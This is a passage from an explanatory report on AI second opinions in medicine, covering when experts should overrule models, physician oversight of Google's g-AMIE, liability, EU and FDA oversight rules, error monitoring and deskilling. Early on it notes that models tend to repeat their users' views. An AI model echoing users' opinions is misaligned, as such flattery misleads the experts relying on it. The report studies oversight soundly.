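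When a model lacks information that an expert has, the expert should provide it before overruling the model. If a doctor adds that the patient's ankles are swollen and the model changes its answer, the disagreement may disappear. She should enter only the finding, not her own conclusion, because models tend to repeat their users' views. If the model's answer stays the same, she needs a further reason to reject it, such as evidence that it handles this kind of finding badly.

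A second argument is that experts catch the model's errors, which is true in some tasks but not in others. Overruling the model improves accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the model in the cases where the expert overrules it. The ear specialists described earlier were right in only about a third of the cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

The lung pathologists did much worse by this measure. Their final diagnosis differed from the model's prediction in about 350 readings where the model was right and only 27 where it was wrong, so at most about one override in 14 can have been correct. They would have made far fewer errors by following the model every time. The opposite happened when people identified birds, which they did better than the AI on their own and better still with its help.

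Patients need someone who can explain a decision and who must answer for it if it goes wrong, but that person does not have to decide each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to treat patients through AI. In some cases, no person would supervise each decision. The company would have a provider-patient relationship with anyone who relied on the service as a patient.

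Under the bill, an AI service would move beyond its provisional licence once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". But if the state took more than 90 days to decide on a provisional licence, the company would get one automatically on the basis of its own sworn statement. The sworn statement is a weak safeguard. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Still, the proposal shows that lawmakers could make a company answerable without requiring a doctor to approve every case.

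Finally, patients and clients may want a person to decide. In an experiment mentioned earlier, participants wanted the physician to form an assessment before receiving AI support. However, people can want someone to listen and explain without wanting that person to overrule a more accurate model. A patient who does want a human decision is entitled to that preference, but should know that the decision may be less accurate.

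Some decisions depend on the values of the person affected rather than on accuracy. Whether an operation is worth its risks depends on what the patient wants from life, and a client may reasonably settle a lawsuit that a lawyer expects to win. The patient or client should have the last word on such questions, however good the model is.

### Four rules for settling disagreements

The invented audit of 1,000 cases from earlier can be used to compare the main rules. Only the model was right in 80 cases, and only the expert was right in 60. Both were wrong in another 15, and the comparison assumes that no rule would correct those.

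| Who decides | Errors per 1,000 cases | When the rule works best |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 95 | The expert is right in most disagreements, or has information that nobody can give the model |
| The model | 75 | The model is right in most disagreements, has the relevant information, and makes errors that people can spot and reverse in time |
| An independent second expert | 69 | Errors are costly, there is time for another review, and the second expert does not share the first one's blind spots |
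| The model when confident, otherwise the expert | 45 | The model beats the expert at high confidence and loses to the expert at low confidence |

The figure for the second expert assumes that she sees both answers without knowing whose they are. She picks the right one in 54 of the 60 cases where the first expert was right, but in only 32 of the 80 where the first expert was wrong, because cases that mislead one doctor often mislead another. Her 140 reviews result in 26 fewer errors than following the first expert, but only six fewer than following the model. A second expert with a different specialty or an extra test result might do better.

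The last row assumes that the model is confident in 90 of the 140 disagreements and right in 70 of those, but right in only 10 of the other 50. This rule does best in the example because the confidence score is highly informative. If the score were uninformative, the same rule would produce about 82 errors, which is worse than always following the model. A hospital should therefore test the score on its own disagreements before adopting the rule.

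Insulin dosing seems to suit the second rule. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their doses. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong, and the next dose can correct it. Software can also adjust doses between appointments, so the AI may have been faster because it made changes more often, not because it chose better doses.

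Laws can prohibit leaving a decision to a model, however accurate it is. Arizona passed one in 2025 that, according to *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (Cristante, 2026), affirms that an algorithm will not have the final say on medical decisions.

The comparison also treats all errors as equally serious. If either the radiologist or the software flags possible bleeding in the brain, the safest course may be to act on the warning until another scan rules out bleeding.

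### When the model interviews and the physician approves

In a second opinion, the expert usually handles the case and the model comments. Google reversed the roles in guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a system based on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, explain how it works:

1. The model interviews the patient by text. It first takes a full history, then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and finally asks the patient to confirm a summary.
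2. A second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or advice for that patient.
3. The system writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician later reads the note and the transcript, edits what she likes, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, but the patient gets no advice until she approves it.

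The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews and were also barred from giving advice. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. Other physicians rated the results.

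| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

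The actors also preferred g-AMIE, rating it higher for listening and empathy. This is some evidence that patients don't always want a person to ask the questions, though actors in a text chat may respond differently from worried patients.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. They improved more of the human groups' diagnoses, with 12 for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other human group. This fits the *JAMA* essay's argument that a reviewer has less to offer as the first opinion gets better. But 60 scenarios are too few to show whether a physician would stop a rare and dangerous plan, which may be the main reason to have a physician review the plans.

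The raters judged the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In the other half, the problem was usually that she had not edited the notes properly. Six of the 60 interviews also contained advice that the second agent should have removed.

The comparison with human interviewers probably favors g-AMIE, because clinicians do not normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates the clinicians. The approval step was also time-consuming, as reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

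### How lawsuits push doctors to defer

The law can influence a doctor's decision even where hospital policy gives her the last word. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

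When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but the article does not give those percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Fewer jurors also sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate.

The AI's error rate matters because jurors hear only about the case in which the expert was wrong to overrule it. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 200 AI warnings a year and is right about 196 of them. The other four patients may sue, and each jury will hear about a single, correct warning. Telling jurors how often the software raises false alarms reminds them of the cases they do not see.

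A radiologist who fears such a lawsuit could order another scan after every warning. In this example, she would find the four missed cases but also order 196 unnecessary scans. That could be worthwhile for a brain bleed but not for a harmless nodule, yet the legal pressure is the same for both. Bernstein worries that this defensive medicine will raise costs and make patients anxious. Legal pressure might also do some good among experts who too often reject correct advice.

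Doctors can also be held liable for following an AI's advice. Richard Anderson, who heads The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics' podcast that a doctor who follows advice outside the accepted standard of care has violated that standard if the patient is harmed. Littrell, who quotes him, also reports his prediction that AI will become the standard of care, at different speeds in different places. Until then, doctors may be safest legally if they follow the AI's advice when it is more cautious and ignore it when it is unusual, even if it is right.

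Mock trials measure first reactions to a short account, without lawyers arguing for weeks over expert testimony. Real cases are still scarce, and *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (KevinMD, 2026) reports that Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI so far. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the court did not hold the developer of heart-screening software liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A rule that gives doctors the last word can therefore also protect the software's developer.

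In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to bear responsibility when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that vendors can use to pass the cost of a claim to their customers. The AMA represents the people it wants to protect, but its proposal is sound in principle, since whoever chooses the software and sets the workload can do the most to prevent harm.

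Until the law is clearer, a doctor who overrules a model should record the finding that led her to do so and any further check she made. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk. The hospital should keep a record of the model's local false-alarm rate for the same reason. The drawback is that a log kept for an audit may also give a patient's lawyer a list of every warning the doctor rejected.

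### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many AI medical devices and tools that help judges research and apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

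Article 14 requires that someone be able to step in, but it does not generally require a person to decide every case. An arrangement in which the model normally decides could therefore comply if the overseer has a real chance to intervene.

These duties did not yet apply to AI medical devices in December 2026. The Act as passed set a start date of August 2027 for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. For other high-risk uses, including tools for judges, the original date was August 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. A court buying such a tool should confirm which date is in force.

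American rules approach oversight less directly. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device under a 2016 law. Among other conditions, exempt software must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA has also taken the view that software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the doctor would not have time to review that basis.

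The guidance is not binding. A developer meets the condition by making review possible, and the guidance does not oblige a doctor to carry it out. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

### Reviewers without time, information or authority

A reviewer who lacks time cannot provide the oversight that these rules describe. By a rough estimate from the g-AMIE results, a physician who could handle 20 full text consultations in a day could review about 33 AI interviews. If her employer assigned her 100, she would have about a third as much time for each, and the physicians in the study often edited badly even with the full time.

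The physician also needs to see the data the model used. The AMA warns that a system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. Software can make them easier to verify by showing the date and source of each result beside the recommendation. In triage, a system may wrongly rate how sick a patient is without the attending doctor finding out. Catching these errors requires someone to check a sample of the patients the system ranked as less urgent.

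A written policy may not show who has the last word in practice. A doctor may have the formal right to overrule the model but have to justify each override to a manager, while never having to justify accepting the model's advice. Penda's practice of sending clinicians their rates of unresolved red alerts seems to have helped them act on good advice, but it could also discourage them from rejecting bad advice. A hospital that uses such figures should also credit overrides that turn out to be right.

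Article 26 makes the organisation responsible for appointing competent overseers and giving them real authority, so a hospital cannot meet its duty by having a doctor sign decisions she has no chance to examine. In a lawsuit, though, her signature may make her the easiest person to blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. If a hospital can't give reviewers enough time for every case, it would do better, where the law allows, to have them properly examine the low-confidence cases and a random sample, and to accept responsibility for the rest itself.

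## Monitoring errors, model changes and experts' skills

Doctors see a model's alerts one patient at a time, so they can easily miss that it performs badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

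A hospital that adopts AI second opinions needs someone to keep counting errors. It also has to watch for changes that no test before launch can reveal, such as the supplier replacing the model or the experts losing skill.

### Six stages of oversight

Amoei and colleagues propose six stages of governance to keep the model accurate and to stop its errors from converging with the clinicians'.

1. Procurement. The buyer makes the purchase conditional on a signed dossier of how the model fails, the right to test it silently on local cases, and access to its logs.
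2. Assurance before launch. Evaluators run the paired-error audit and decide whether the model is accurate enough and shares few enough errors with the clinicians.
3. Workflow design. Clinicians record their own judgment in every case before they see the model's.
4. Targeted oversight. Reviewers look at cases with warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases. The sign may be in the model's output, such as an unsupported citation, agreement with an unsafe premise or a different answer on a second run. It may also be a rare, atypical or urgent illness.
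5. Continuous surveillance. The hospital repeats the audit's four counts on samples from daily practice and looks for a rise in shared errors or a fall in the clinician errors that the model catches.
6. Accountability and control of updates. The hospital names the people who have the power to pause the tool. Whenever the version changes significantly or a safety problem appears, they have to repeat the audit.

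The fourth stage can't replace the fifth. If a clinician and a model both mistake a heart problem for a common cold, the case won't look unusual, so no reviewer will open it. Reviewers can find such errors only by checking a random sample that includes cases where the clinician and the model agreed.

The scheme is still a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues have not compared targeted review with simpler methods. They expect repeated audits to be hardest where suppliers update their models often.

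### A minimal log

The fifth stage needs a record of each case with at least these fields:

| Field | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Expert's first judgment | Shows what the expert would have decided without the advice |
| Model version and instructions | Links errors to a particular version |
| Advice, and whether it appeared on the screen | Shows what the expert could have followed |
| Final decision | Shows whether the advice changed anything |
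| Later outcome | Shows who was right |

For the baby in Nairobi, the entry would list the diagnosis of a cold, the model version in use, the model's advice to examine the heart, the referral, and the heart problem that the specialist confirmed. The outcome is the most expensive field to fill in, so most hospitals will have to establish it only for a random sample of cases. They should also store the information the model received, because they will need it when a new version arrives.

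### Three months of invented data

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 cases a month, and its experts' first judgments are wrong in 95 of them each month. In the first month, the model makes the same errors as in the invented audit earlier in this report, and experts accept 60% of its good corrections and 20% of its bad ones. The second month shows what happens if the supplier installs a more accurate version and experts accept the same shares of good and bad corrections. The third shows what happens if the old version stays but experts start to defer to it, accepting 90% of good corrections and 80% of bad ones.

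| | Old version | New version | Old version, more deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Errors shared with the expert | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Expert errors that the model could correct | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Expert errors rescued | 48 | 33 | 72 |
| Right answers spoiled | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Errors in the final decision | 59 | 66 | 71 |
| Final decisions that agree with the model | 92.0% | 96.2% | 98.0% |

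The new version of the model makes a fifth fewer errors, yet patients are worse off because more of its errors now fall on cases that the experts also get wrong. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift", a term that also covers users who learn to defer to the model.

The update hurts the experts who were best at telling good advice from bad, but it can help others. If experts accept a share *a* of good corrections and a share *b* of bad ones, they lose 25*a* rescues with the new version and avoid 40*b* spoiled answers. Experts who accept 40% of good corrections and 30% of bad ones would make 79 errors with the new version and 81 with the old.

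Agreement with the model rises in both of the bad months. It would also rise, to 93.8%, if experts learned to accept 90% of good corrections and only 10% of bad ones, which would halve their errors to 29. A manager therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether care is getting better or worse, and rewarding agreement encourages the behaviour in the third month. Sánchez makes a similar point about how often clinicians override a model. Few overrides may mean that clinicians accept everything, that the model is accurate, that the cases are easy or that the software gives them no way to disagree.

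### Testing a new version on old cases

Repeating the audit takes much less work with a good log. The hospital already has the experts' first judgments and the outcomes, so it only has to run the new version on the stored cases and count the errors again. In the example, this would have exposed the 40 shared errors before any patient was affected. Rerunning stored cases would not show how experts respond to the new version's advice, which may be longer or more persuasive, so the first weeks after an update still need closer checking.

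Suppliers do not always announce changes to their models, and Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that a hospital may not know when one has been made. They suggest tracking the cost and response time of each query, since a sudden shift can be a sign that the model's behaviour has changed. A hospital could also rerun a fixed set of cases every week and investigate when the answers vary more than usual.

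### When to pause the tool

Someone should set the limits before launch and allow for chance variation. Even if nothing has changed, a hospital that expects 15 shared errors a month will see 20 or more about one month in eight, so a limit of 20 would cause frequent false stops. It will see 25 or more only about one month in 90, and a limit of 25 would still almost certainly catch the new version's 40. A hospital that can check only 250 cases a month would need about four months to gather the same evidence.

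If wrong advice contributed to a death, or if alerts have stopped appearing on screens, the person in charge should be able to pause the tool the same day, without waiting for a monthly count. That person should not answer only to the department that relies on the tool to save time. Kellogg and colleagues add that a hospital must decide in advance who will find the cause of a failure and who needs to be told about it. The remedy may be as simple as new instructions for the model.

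### Monitoring abilities instead of applications

A hospital that uses one model for dozens of tasks can't easily monitor each one separately. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they share, such as summarising, classifying, translating or supporting decisions.

Developers trained older medical software for one task on one population, so it got worse as patients changed, and hospitals monitored each program for that decline. General language models are not trained for a particular clinical task, so there is less reason to expect this kind of decline. However, a weakness in summarising can affect every application that uses the model to summarise.

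They imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded visits and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in all three tasks. The pattern becomes clear only when someone combines the error reports and finds that omissions occur when the input is very long. Shortening the input first fixes the problem in all three tasks.

Pooling omission counts across applications makes it easier to tell a real increase from chance. Suppose three applications normally have 10 omissions each a month, and this month each has 16. Each team could reasonably put its count down to chance, which would produce one that high about one month in 20. The combined count is 48 instead of 30, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 months.

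Pooling can also hide a problem. If the discharge instructions had 22 omissions and the other two applications stayed at 10 each, the discharge team's count would be alarming, because chance would produce it about once in 1,400 months. The combined count of 42 would be less alarming, since it would occur by chance about once in 45 months. Hospitals should therefore check both the separate and combined counts.

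To save more labour, Kellogg and colleagues propose that a second model screen the outputs and people review what it flags. People would also have to check the screening model periodically, because it may miss the same errors as the first model. The approach can't cover unreported tools that staff have built for themselves, and the riskiest applications still need their own oversight. None of the proposed measures counts errors that the model and the expert both make, so a hospital using the model for second opinions still needs the paired counts.

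### The Polish endoscopists

Pausing a tool is safe only if people can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for marking possible polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. The equipment then switched the software on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

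Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less attentive without them. But the patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed places for people on waiting lists. The centres' caseload in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors who saw many more patients may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when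 they search for polyps.

With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% a few months earlier, when they worked without it. The study can't show whether the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it or whether there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that, if it is right, earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with unaided doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

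In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation that they call "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

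### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Without the software, the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before the period of use and 30.0% after it. Among the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3% and 27.2% (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is compatible with a smaller one.

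The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because doctors would still be used to prompts at the start of an outage or sudden pause. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

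Beginners may even improve their skills by training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with such software later performed better on their own, but the study included only six endoscopists.

### Language models and reasoning

Finding a polyp depends mostly on attention, so these results may be weak evidence about diagnosis or checking a proof. In August 2026, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) found little empirical evidence that AI will cause widespread loss of skill among professionals. The closest experiments on language models tested different people on different tasks.

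In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online participants solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed the model without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, people who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who scored 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the model, so the hints may not explain the difference. The session, about 15 minutes long, was also too short to show that anyone lost a skill they already had, and some participants may have done worse just because they were annoyed to lose the help.

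*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews longer and more realistic trials, some of which found that AI harmed learning and others that it helped. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another trial, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied conventionally. But access to an assistant raised unaided test scores in a trial with 211 participants, and most of the gain remained a week later. The medical students in China described earlier also did somewhat better after using AI than without it, and best when it had asked them questions.

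Most of this evidence is about people who are still learning. It supports giving trainees hints or questions before answers, but it doesn't show that an experienced physician or mathematician who consults a model every day will reason worse in five years.

### Unaided work as practice and as a test

Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. The technology then improved until they could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison works less well for second opinions, which depend on the expert's independent judgment as well as the model's output. If that judgment deteriorates, the expert will catch fewer of the model's errors, even while the model is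 working normally.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the software off. Both ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence for either. Mori told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If their skill really declined, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may help more if doctors find out afterwards what they missed.

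There is a stronger case for using unaided work to measure experts' skills. Fan points out that records of AI use show how well people perform with help, but not how well they would perform alone. The first judgments in the log provide part of this missing information, and recording them gives experts some practice in every case. But people may try less hard when they know that help is coming, as the kidney trial suggested, so a hospital also needs some cases where no help will follow.

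It can get these in two ways. One is to switch the model off on randomly chosen days, which also shows how much the model is still helping. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one with the usual 80% probability takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so this method can reveal a change in a department but rarely in one doctor. Changes in the mix of patients can also look like changes in skill. Sánchez, who proposes regular unaided audits, says nobody knows how often to hold them.

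The other way is to give experts old cases with known answers, including some that the model got wrong. Every expert sees cases of similar difficulty, and no patient goes without the model's help when it might have found a cancer. But people may concentrate harder in a test than in ordinary work. A hospital could use test cases every few months to track individual experts, and switch the model off for real patients only where its benefit is still in doubt.
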